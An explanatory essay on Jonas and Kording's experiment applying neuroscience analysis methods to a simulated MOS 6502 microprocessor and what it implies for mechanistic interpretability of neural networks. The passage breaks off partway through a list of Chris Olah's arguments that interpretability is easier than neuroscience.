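# "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" and Its Warning for Neural Network Interpretability

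## What did Jonas and Kording set out to test?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tests the methods neuroscientists use to work out how brains process information. Jonas, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Kording, a neuroscientist then at Northwestern University, applied those methods to a simulated computer chip from the 1970s, the MOS 6502, as though it were a brain. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's findings against the right answer. They concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip computes. They posted a preprint on 26 May 2016, and PLOS Computational Biology published the final version on 12 January 2017.

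The study concerns brains, but people who study artificial neural networks also read it. These networks are programs made of many simple numerical units, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between the units. Because nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows, its makers can have a complete copy of it and still not know how it arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field disable units, look for what each unit responds to and summarise the activity of many units at once, much as neuroscientists do with neurons. Some of them cite the chip study as a warning. Jonas and Kording themselves named neural networks as another human-made system that scientists were trying to reverse-engineer, and remarked that the more complex ones were still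 opaque.

### Too little data, or no way to check?

Jonas and Kording set out to test a belief they call popular in neuroscience, that the field mainly lacks data and that larger and richer recordings, together with good analysis software, will reveal how the brain processes information. Public money was funding such recordings. President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme for new neurotechnologies, on 2 April 2013, as Godwin (2013) reported in *Barack Obama, Neuroscientist in Chief?*. The programme invested roughly $4 billion over a decade, according to Weiler in *The BRAIN Initiative*.

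*The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas's short note on the project, describes a circular problem. Nobody can tell whether an analysis method works without the data it is meant for, and nobody can tell whether the data will be useful without a method that works. Recording more data does not solve this problem. Even if an algorithm extracted an account of a brain's workings from a complete recording, nobody could say whether the account was correct, because there is no ground truth for a brain, meaning no independently known answer against which to check a method's output.

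Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, a system whose workings are already known. They could record everything on the chip, so if a method failed to show how it works, a shortage of data couldn't be the reason. A method that succeeded on the chip might still fail on a brain, but they thought any good idea for understanding the brain should pass this test.

### The radio and the computer

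Others had proposed similar tests in jest. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik credited the idea to a high school mathematics teacher, who had recommended trying an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and he was puzzled that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. He imagined biologists at work on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They sort the parts by shape and colour. They remove parts one at a time, or shoot at working radios with metal particles, to see what stops the music. Rival laboratories quarrel over whether a long metal object or a graphite one matters, until someone finds the switch that selects between them.

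By the end, the biologists have catalogued every part and the effect of removing it. They can replace a component that has visibly burnt out, but they can't fix the radio if several components are out of tune, because the fault wouldn't show in the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use, because their diagrams of boxes and arrows permit few clear predictions, unlike an engineer's standard, quantitative circuit diagrams.

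Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, applied the joke to neuroscience. One researcher fits the computer's motherboard with an EEG cap, whose electrodes normally record voltages from the scalp. Others photograph the heat that each component gives off and publish papers on "networks" of parts that warm up together. A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers with hammer damage and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. Many of these findings are true, but nobody in the story learns how a computer works. Brown thinks neuroscience lacks a shared mechanistic theory, a model of how the parts together produce the behaviour, from which researchers could derive hypotheses and test them.

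Both men decided what their imaginary researchers would find, which limits how much the stories can prove. Jonas and Kording ran an actual experiment. They judged a radio much too simple to stand in for a nervous system, so they looked for something more complex that people still understood completely.

### How the chip works

The MOS 6502 went on sale in the mid-1970s for $25, about a tenth of the price of competing chips, according to Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*. The chip and its close variants ran many machines, including the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console.

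The microprocessor is built from transistors, which are switches with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal determines whether current can pass between the other two. A few transistors form a logic gate, a circuit that turns inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Several gates make a one-bit adder. It takes two binary digits, A and B, together with a carry from the column to the right, and produces a sum digit S and a carry for the column to the left, so that

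A + B + carry in = S + 2 × carry out.

If A and B are both 1 and there is no incoming carry, the sum digit is 0 and the outgoing carry is 1, giving 10, which is two in binary. A row of eight such adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add two bytes (eight-digit binary numbers). The row is in the arithmetic logic unit, the module that does the chip's addition, subtraction and similar operations. Near it are the registers, small stores that each hold one byte while the chip is working on it.

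All these parts carry out one repeating cycle. The chip fetches the next instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that enable some modules and disable others. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, the signals connect those registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which produces the sum. A later instruction may write the result back to memory. This cycle produces everything a player sees on the screen, and the game itself is only a list of instructions in memory. Different games use the same adder, and no part of the chip is built for a particular game.

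Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description. It describes the processor mainly in terms of modules such as registers and adders rather than single transistors, much as a neuroscientist might speak of the hippocampus without listing its neurons.

### From photographs to a netlist

Programmers had always known the 6502's instructions, but how the physical chip carried them out was much more obscure, because its designers had drawn the layout by hand and the original drawing had gone missing. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the circuit from the chip itself in a project called Visual6502, and they explain the procedure in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010). James dissolved the plastic casing in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface of the chip through a microscope. He then stripped the chip down to its silicon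 base and photographed it again. The team used the aligned images to obtain the outline of every wire, contact and conducting region in each layer.

The team's software then worked out the circuit from where the shapes overlapped. There is a transistor wherever a wire of one kind crosses a conducting strip of silicon, and an electrical connection wherever a contact joins two layers. The result was a netlist, the complete list of the chip's transistors and the wires that join them. James and colleagues made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each as they went. Jonas and Kording compare the netlist to a connectome, the full wiring diagram of a nervous system, and say it came from a mixture of algorithms and human labelling. People did a large share of the work. According to Visual 6502's *F.A.Q.*, the team spent about two months on automatic tracing and found it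 more trouble than drawing the outlines by hand.

The netlist has 3,510 switching transistors, and Jonas and Kording's analyses use only these. The team inferred another 1,018 transistors, which act more or less as fixed resistors, from the circuit's layout because the photographs did not show them. The best evidence that the netlist is right is that it ran real Atari games when simulated together with the Atari's graphics chip, which the team also reconstructed. Cox (2011) concluded from this, in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, that the netlist was probably very close to correct.

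The simulation simplifies the electronics. Its transistors switch instantly and fully, and it leaves out resistance, capacitance and leakage, as Visual 6502 acknowledges. This probably helps the investigator in this experiment, because it removes the messy electrical effects of a physical chip and keeps the logic.

Jonas and Kording used a faster version of the simulator, which ran about 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with about a million for the original chip. It gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, roughly 1.5 gigabytes per second. By comparison, they wrote, most brain recordings cover hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. They could also interfere with any part of the chip, for example by forcing one transistor to stay on and running the game again.

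They expected the chip to be an easier subject in other ways too. It always does the same thing from the same starting point, and it has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. They placed the processor nearer in scale and specialisation to *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm, than to a mouse.

### Three games as three behaviours

An experiment on an animal needs a behaviour to observe, so Jonas and Kording treated each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as one behaviour of the chip. They also tried Asteroids, but kept only the three games that reliably produced pictures.

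The word "behaviour" suggests more than Jonas and Kording simulated. They recorded ten seconds of the chip starting up and running each game, a little over 250 frames of picture. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow for play of any useful length and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

Using whole games also affected what the methods could find. Neuroscientists often try to design a task that engages a single kind of computation, so that a change in performance points to one function. A game, by contrast, uses nearly everything the processor can do. Jonas and Kording mention that they could in principle have written a program that repeated the same sum. They kept to games because researchers have no comparable way to load custom code into an animal, and because many neuroscientists were becoming interested in natural behaviour.

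### What would count as understanding

Anyone who reports that a method failed to produce understanding has to say what would have counted as success. Jonas and Kording discuss several standards. They attribute the simplest, repair, to Lazebnik, and in their preprint they add that on this view being able to fix a broken system is sufficient for understanding it. Lazebnik's own story suggests that this standard is too weak, because his biologists can replace a blackened component and get the radio playing again without learning what the component does.

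A more demanding standard is replacement. Under this standard, a scientist understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic part could take its place. Some engineers are attempting this for sensory and memory systems. Archaeology magazine reported that an enthusiast loaded the Visual6502 netlist into a programmable chip, connected it to an old Atari and ran games on it. A perfect copy of the wiring can work even for someone who has no idea what the wiring does, so the standard requires the description as well as a working substitute.

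The third standard comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who with Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, which for the chip's adder is finding the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure the system follows and the internal representations it uses. The adder's procedure is to add binary digits column by column and carry. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, in this case a particular arrangement of transistors. Other algorithms also add, and other hardware could run the same algorithm, so an explanation at one level doesn't determine the explanation at the level below. Marr doubted that one could understand such a system from its parts alone. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*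 quotes his comparison of such an attempt to understanding a bird's flight "by studying only feathers". An explanation in Marr's sense has to cover all three levels, and Jonas and Kording observe that this standard is considerably harder to meet than repair.

For their own experiment, Jonas and Kording asked how small circuit elements give rise to computation, a question that undergraduate courses in computer architecture answer. The known answer is the hierarchy from transistor to gate to adder to module, plus the cycle of instructions that the modules carry out. They compared each method's result with this description and judged in words, without a numerical threshold, how much it had helped. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on how much one expects of an explanation. Their own standard was high, and they regarded even a correct map of which part of the chip performs which function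 as only a first step.

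## What did each method find, and what did it miss?

Jonas and Kording ran seven analyses on the simulated chip. They started with its wiring, then broke and recorded single transistors, and finished by recording all 3,510 transistors at once.

### Grouping transistors by their connections

Anatomists sort neurons into types partly by what the neurons connect to, and an algorithm can attempt the same with a complete wiring diagram. The algorithm for the chip came from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). Its model assumes that every unit belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two units depends only on their types and the distance d between them. The chance follows the curve

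1 / (1 + exp((d − μ) / λ)),

rescaled to run between a minimum and a maximum probability. Here μ is the distance at which the curve has dropped halfway, and it differs from one pair of types to another, while λ sets how sharply the curve drops. The algorithm searches for the assignment of units to types that best explains the observed connections. The number of types comes out of the search too.

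Jonas and Kording applied this algorithm to the part of the chip that contains three registers, X, Y and S. Each transistor has three terminals, a gate that controls it and two others called C1 and C2. They made six tables of connections, one for each pairing of terminals, such as the gate of one transistor with the C1 of another. The algorithm found several types of transistor. One type consisted of clocked transistors, which hold a stored digit. Two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Another controlled how the registers exchange data with one of the chip's internal buses (shared sets of wires).

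In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented the algorithm's grouping of transistors as a success, because a computer architect would recognise the groups. Two years later they called the same result superficially impressive and said it came nowhere near explaining how the processor works. Both judgements are reasonable, since the earlier paper tested only whether the algorithm could find sensible groups.

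All 3,510 transistors are physically the same kind of switch, so the groups reflect positions in a circuit. It would be wrong to read them as different kinds of component, as one might with groups of neurons. The two inverter groups differ in whether C1 or C2 connects to ground, but the reconstruction could not consistently tell these terminals apart, so the split may come from the labelling.

The wiring does contain the answer for someone who knows what to look for. Shirriff (2013), in *The 6502 CPU's overflow flag explained at the silicon level*, used the Visual6502 reconstruction to explain the circuit that detects when the sum of two signed numbers doesn't fit in a byte. He began with the rule for the circuit's output, a one-digit flag that becomes 1 if the leading digits of both numbers are 0 and a carry arrives from the next column, or if both are 1 and no carry arrives. He then showed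 the gates that carry out the rule, the transistors that make up the gates, and the shapes in the silicon that form the transistors. Shirriff already knew how transistors form a NAND gate and what the flag was for. The clustering algorithm worked without either fact, and Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm that got much further than clustering in inferring function from anatomy.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

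In a lesion study, researchers disable one part of a brain and see which behaviours fail. Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then started each of the three games and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports 1,565 transistors whose lesion stopped none of the games and 1,560 whose lesion stopped all three. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. These counts total 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one count is slightly off.

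Some of the 1,565 lesions classed as having "no effect" may have had one, because a game could draw its first frame and go wrong later. A lesion's effect also depends on the type of gate. A transistor that is stuck on permanently holds the output of a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, at 0, but it only makes a NAND gate ignore one of its inputs.

The 186 transistors are easy to misinterpret. Disabling some of them stops only Donkey Kong, and a neuroscientist using the logic of brain lesion studies might well conclude that these transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong. A simplified, invented example shows how such a transistor can arise in an adder.

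A column of the adder should pass on a carry if at least two of its inputs (A, B and the incoming carry) are 1. It checks whether A and B are both 1 with a NAND gate, which has two transistors one after the other on a path to ground. Each transistor switches on when its input is 1, and the gate's output drops to 0 only when both are on. If a lesion forces the transistor for A to stay on, the gate behaves as though A were always 1, so the column treats A and B as both 1 whenever B is 1.

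Suppose the column uses this gate only to work out its carry. The lesion then causes a wrong carry for exactly one of the eight possible combinations of A, B and incoming carry: A = 0, B = 1 and no incoming carry. If the damaged column is the rightmost, 4 + 1 (100 + 001 in binary) comes out as 7 instead of 5, because the column passes on a carry it shouldn't. The sum 1 + 4 still comes out as 5.

Now suppose that Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds 4 and 1 in that order to find a location in memory. The game then looks in the wrong place and never draws a picture. The other two games don't add those numbers in that order before their first frame, so they start normally. In the experiment, the transistor would count as one that only Donkey Kong needs, although its job is to help add two digits. A programmer could remove this apparent specialisation by swapping the two numbers.

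The real adder also has circuitry that only some programs use. *Reverse-engineering the 8085's decimal adjust circuitry* (2013) describes the 6502's decimal mode, in which the chip automatically corrects the results of addition and subtraction for decimal digits. A fault in the correction circuitry alone would harm only the programs that switch decimal mode on.

Jonas and Kording called the idea of a game-specific transistor "grossly misleading" and thought the pattern was unlikely to carry over to other games. It is correct to say that this game cannot start without this transistor, but that explains very little. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas called the gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps compute "incredibly vast".

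### Transistors that seem to respond to brightness

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity at each value of some external quantity. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. They compared each transistor's spike count over the preceding 100 time steps with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They used Space Invaders because it gave the most even spread of brightness, although each game has only a few colours and therefore few brightness levels.

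A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel. Some of their tuning curves had a single peak, and others were more complicated. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors, and they knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly related to pixel brightness.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that the transistors' apparent tuning to brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a game clears its memory while the screen is dark and runs a drawing routine while the screen is bright, any transistor that the drawing routine uses heavily will seem to respond to brightness, even one that only helps count the routine's steps. Chance may also have contributed, since with 3,510 transistors and only a few brightness levels, some striking tuning curves would probably appear whatever the transistors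 do.

A neuron's tuning curve has the same ambiguity. The neuron may calculate the quantity it is tuned to, supply an input to the calculation or receive the result, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Kording instead proposed running many programs and relating the transistors' activity to the instructions, in the slides for *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, a talk on the project with Jonas.

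### Weak correlations and brain-like rhythms

Jonas and Kording next did two analyses of transistors in groups. They took 64 transistors whose activity was close to the average and recorded them for the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. A "spike word" is a string of 64 ones and zeros that records which of these transistors are spiking at a given moment. As a group, the transistors were far from independent, although the weak or absent correlation between most pairs suggested otherwise. If they were independent, shuffling the data would not change how often a word contains a given number of spikes, but it changed this distribution a great deal.

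Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many of them. If n units each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

n v (1 + (n − 1) ρ).

If 64 units have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the variance of their total activity is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Researchers have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects in neurons, and often expect to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and produced very similar statistics, so we can't infer much from the pattern about the kind of interaction behind it.

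Neuroscientists also record the combined activity of many nearby cells, a signal called the local field potential. To imitate it, Jonas and Kording added up the switching of the transistors around a point, giving less weight to those further away, and smoothed the result over four time steps. They did this for several regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong.

The signals looked quite like recordings from a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and signal strength fell as frequency rose, roughly following a power law, which means it was proportional to a fixed power of the frequency. Many researchers take a power law in brain recordings as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, such as activity that dies out and activity that spreads. Jonas and Kording found it very hard to believe that a processor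 does this. They had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies, and they concluded that many copies of one simple element can produce a rich mixture of rhythms.

The rhythms were real and may have reflected repetition in the chip's activity. But their frequencies and locations were by-products of the computation and showed little about how information moves through the chip.

### Which region influences which?

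Granger causality is a statistical test of whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. To test whether signal X helps predict signal Y, an analyst fits two models:

Model 1: Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + … + aₖY(t − k) + error

Model 2: Y(t) = c₁Y(t − 1) + … + cₖY(t − k) + b₁X(t − 1) + … + bₖX(t − k) + error

If the errors of model 2 are reliably smaller, X "Granger-causes" Y. Despite the name, this doesn't establish that X causes Y, because a signal can help predict another without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, which includes the past of the other recorded signals in both models, so that the test measures only what X adds to the prediction. They applied it to the regional signals, using 100 one-millisecond recordings for each game and the previous 20 time steps as input to the models.

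The signals came from the registers, the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), the status bits (which record, for example, whether the last sum overflowed) and two parts of the instruction decoder. The table compares the main results with the chip's design. Jonas and Kording did not assess whether the link from decoder to registers was correct, but it agrees with their description of the decoder.

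| Result of the analysis | What the design shows |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Right |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Right |
| The decoder influences the registers | Right: its signals enable and disable them |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers in Pitfall | Wrong: it does |

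A neuroscientist with only the left-hand column could not tell the right results from the wrong ones. More recording might not help, because it would not necessarily remove the plausible causes of the errors. Both parts of the decoder respond to the same instructions, so one may help predict the other without affecting it. In Pitfall, the chip may have made little use of the path from the accumulator to the registers during those recordings. If so, the test result was accurate for the recordings but misleading as a general description of the chip.

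In his slides, Kording groups the correlations, the regional rhythms and Granger causality together, asks how to make these methods work, and answers "No idea!"

### Six signals for the whole chip

Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many units by a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used a form called non-negative matrix factorisation on all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps of each game. The recording is a large table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and whose product comes as close as possible to X. It minimises

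‖WH − X‖².

H contains the underlying signals, or components, and W gives the strength of each component in each transistor. With six components, about 621,000 numbers replace 351 million. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because that made the results easiest to interpret.

They then compared each component from Space Invaders with 25 chip signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase, which matches the clock's two-phase design. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

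This is the best result of the seven, because the method recovered real signals that matter to the chip. It is less impressive as a discovery, since Jonas and Kording recognised the signals by comparing them with a list of known ones, and nobody has such a list for a brain. The finding also explains little, because the chip uses its clock for everything, so knowing about the clock doesn't help anyone tell an addition from a comparison. In their preprint, Jonas and Kording added that much cruder recordings could probably have revealed these signals, since the signals affect the whole chip.

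"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" gives several reasons why the method did no better. The recordings covered only the start-up of three games, so the data left out much of what the processor can do. The method can only add components together, while a transistor's effect often depends on what other transistors are doing. It also cannot represent the chip's hierarchy of transistors, gates and adders.

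### Three ways to fall short

The worst outcome was a false conclusion, such as the inferred link between the two parts of the decoder. A reader could easily draw others from the remaining results, for example that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor or that certain transistors set the brightness of the screen. Further experiments could expose some of these errors. For instance, a fourth game might also fail without the supposed Donkey Kong transistor.

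The rhythms, the power law and the pattern of correlations were real but uninformative. A longer recording would measure them more precisely without making them more useful, because systems that work in very different ways can produce them.

The groups of transistors, the clock, the read-write signal and the correct Granger links also belong in a correct account of the chip, but they are at the wrong level to explain what it does. A Granger link from the registers to the accumulator is correct, but it doesn't show that the chip has just added two numbers, or how. To get from these findings to an explanation, someone would have to work out the levels in between.

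Better software would not have found most of what the methods missed. When reviewers of the 2015 clustering paper asked about its limits, Jonas and Kording replied that an algorithm can fail by not solving the problem it was built for, or by solving it when scientists want the answer to a different one. In their example, units varied continuously but the algorithm still sorted them into types. On the chip, the factorisation compactly summarised the activity, but Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the chip computes.

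"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concludes that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", not that the chip is beyond understanding or that neuroscientists are incapable of understanding it. The researchers named changes that could have helped: controlling exactly which code the processor runs during a lesion, and developing methods that search explicitly for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They thought a better theory would have helped most. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

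## Does the failure on a chip say anything about brains or neural networks?

Jonas presented the chip experiments at a Kavli Foundation workshop at MIT in 2015. Some people in the audience told him they had thought of the same experiment ten years earlier. Others, he recalled to Science News, said he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. The first objection is about whether a chip is enough like a brain, and the second is about whether Jonas and Kording used the methods as a competent neuroscientist would.

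### Brains are not chips

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains are redundant, so one circuit can often compensate when another fails. They are also variable, whereas a computer should respond to the same situation the same way every time. Evolution has specialised the brain over millions of years for tasks such as spotting an angry face, while a small team of engineers designed the 6502 to a specification. A chip can run any number of programs, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", and learning keeps changing it. Sejnowski concluded that nobody should expect the methods for understanding one to work on the other.

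Jonas and Kording accept these differences and add more. For instance, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains do far more in parallel. They write that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to the brain. But they argue that the two systems share much of what makes a brain hard to analyse. Both consist of many simple units in a hierarchy of partly specialised modules, and both route information flexibly, hold memories and work on several timescales. Neuroscientists also borrow methods from unrelated fields, and it would be odd if methods this general worked only on brains. One example is Kalman filtering, an engineering technique for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements.

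Brains are more redundant and variable than the chip, which makes the chip easier to study, so these differences don't excuse the methods' failure on it. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), Jonas said the biggest problem with lesions in complex animals was the nervous system's ability to reorganise and recover, which has no known counterpart in the chip. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts a bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself contributes.

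Sejnowski's points about evolution and software are harder to answer. Donkey Kong came out in 1981, years after the 6502, so no designer could have shaped a transistor for it. But evolution and learning can shape a neuron for a particular task, so a neuron that only one behaviour needs might be specialised for it. Jonas and Kording concede that studying tuning is arguably more justified in brains, because brain areas are more strongly modular, although they suspect this modularity may be partly an illusion.

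The chip experiments show that a lesion result or a tuning curve can look the same whether or not there is any specialisation. A neuroscientist who infers specialisation from such a result therefore needs some further reason to think that brains are different. The experiments can't show that a given conclusion about the brain is false.

### Were the experiments naive?

Jonas and Kording say they tested the "naïve use" of the methods. Jonas said in the question session that one critic thought the paper had only shown he was a bad experimentalist. Many colleagues agreed with the criticism of other methods but thought it unfair to the one they used. They may have been right, since Jonas and Kording ran a fairly standard version of each analysis on the start-up of three games. But those who defend a method can also use the chip to show that a better version of it works.

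In the invented example of the lesioned adder, a transistor in one column was stuck on, so a gate treated the digit A as 1 and only Donkey Kong failed. A better experiment could reveal much more about that transistor than the game's failure does. An investigator who could choose the code, and who knew enough to look for a circuit that adds binary digits, could run all eight combinations of A, B and incoming carry through the damaged column. The outgoing carry would be wrong only when A = 0, B = 1 and there was no incoming carry.

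This still doesn't identify the transistor's job. If the column has three such gates, one for each pair of inputs, exactly the same error occurs when the incoming carry's transistor is stuck in the gate that compares the carry with B. The investigator would need the wiring diagram to tell the two faults apart. With control over the code, a theory of addition and the diagram, the investigator could identify the transistor's job, but no one of these would be enough alone.

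Neuroscientists do run experiments of this kind. Hu and colleagues describe one on a part of the mouse cortex whose activity predicts an upcoming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the delay preceding the movement ended. This suggested that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which a single lesion could not have shown. Jonas and Kording disabled only one transistor at a time, so their results don't count against such designs.

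Jonas and Kording were less sure that neuroscience could find the theory it needs. They wrote that if the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, the guessing may never converge. Kording said in the question session that a good theory should explain real-world performance. Jonas still wanted better recordings, but thought that collecting all the data and hoping an algorithm would make sense of it was doomed to fail.

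Some prominent neuroscientists were sympathetic. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that the paper expressed a view most thoughtful people held but hadn't said out loud. He didn't necessarily disagree that current methods might never show how the brain computes, though he expected the right dataset to be useful. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science said the experiment "sends a good message of humility", and thought many years of hard work would eventually bring clarity.

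### The same methods in neural networks

Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial neural networks mainly for what they might imply about brains. They wrote that if the brain learns by anything like the gradual error reduction that trains a network, the difficulty of understanding networks suggests that the brain will be hard to understand too. Interpretability researchers are interested instead in what the chip study might imply about networks, and many of their methods closely resemble the ones used in it.

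| On the chip | In a neural network | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion: force a transistor on and see which games fail | Ablation: remove or overwrite a unit's activity and measure the change in output | What the part does, since different jobs can produce the same failure |
| Tuning curve: plot a transistor's activity against pixel brightness | Feature description: find the inputs that most activate a unit or feature and name what they share | Whether it responds to that thing or to something that accompanies it |
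| Matrix factorisation: summarise all the transistors by six components | Sparse autoencoder: rewrite activity as a few features from a large learned set | Whether the system computes with these components |
| Correlation: compare a component with known chip signals | Probe: train a simple model to read a chosen quantity from the activity | Whether the system uses that quantity |

Some interpretability methods are almost identical to methods in neuroscience. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe is essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which reads information from the pattern of activity across many small volumes of a brain scan.

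The open questions in the table also arise in practice. Hu and colleagues report that after researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. They also cite evidence that networks encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task, so a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

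The match between matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders is mathematical. For the activity x of every unit at one moment, the chip study's factorisation takes the form

x ≈ Wh,

where each column of W is a fixed pattern across the units and h gives the strength of each pattern at that moment.

A sparse autoencoder, in its standard form, first computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds the activity from them:

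f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x ≈ Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the pattern for one feature, and E, b and c are further numbers that training sets. Training minimises

‖x − (Df + c)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

Both methods therefore rebuild activity by adding up fixed patterns in non-negative amounts and penalise squared error. But the chip analysis used six patterns for 3,510 transistors, while a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the network has units. The λ term keeps most features at zero for any one input. The patterns in D may also contain negative numbers, so one feature can cancel part of another.

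The extra penalty term improves on factorisation if the network really does use a few of many features at a time. But it only expresses a preference among descriptions of the activity. For example, the activity (1, 1) in two units can be described using feature P, with pattern (1, 0), and feature Q, with pattern (0, 1), each at strength 1. It can also be described using a single feature R, with pattern (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activity almost perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so the penalty favours R. The network might still handle P and Q separately in its next step.

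Hu and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where sparse autoencoder features are only one possible way to break down the activity. Individual features can differ between independently trained autoencoders, even when the overall space the features cover is reproducible. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the later computation changes as they predicted.

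### Plausible stories

Researchers who cite the chip study as a warning are often concerned that nobody has a standard score for whether an explanation of a network's internals is correct. Engineers can test ideas for improving an image classifier on a public benchmark, where a poor score exposes a bad idea. Without a comparable score for explanations, a tidy cluster of units or a sharp map of important pixels can seem profound until someone runs a stronger test, just as the brightness-tuned transistors would have convinced anyone who didn't know the chip. On this view, researchers should ask before they publish how they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

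*Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the interpretation of transistor tuning as a case of overgeneralisation. A tuning curve describes a unit's responses to the stimuli in the experiment, and the mistake is to assume it describes the unit's general role. Measuring the tuning again in a different setting would help check this assumption. For example, brightness tuning that came from the stages of Space Invaders would probably change in another game.

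*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the chip result much further, to attention maps, probes and activation patching in language models, and describes them all as correlation maps. This goes too far for activation patching, which is an intervention. Researchers copy activity from one run of a network into another and see how the output changes. Jonas and Kording tried nothing quite like this on the chip.

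Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the chip study in a footnote. They argue that researchers know essentially everything about a network's weights and arithmetic but still don't understand the network, much as a biologist might know every reaction in every cell without understanding the organism. The chip study supports this argument. They also say that an explanation's intermediate steps, not just its output, should match the network's. An account of the 6502 that predicted every sum but had no carry digits would fail this requirement.

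In a related warning, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar false positives in work on neural networks. A standard correction fixes the salmon result, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because many different structures in a network can account for the same behaviour. The chip study also suggests that correcting for chance is not enough, since the clock signal was a real effect but explained very little.

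### Does full access make networks easier?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internals of neural networks, thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) he lists six advantages:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.
- They have all the connections and also the strength of each.
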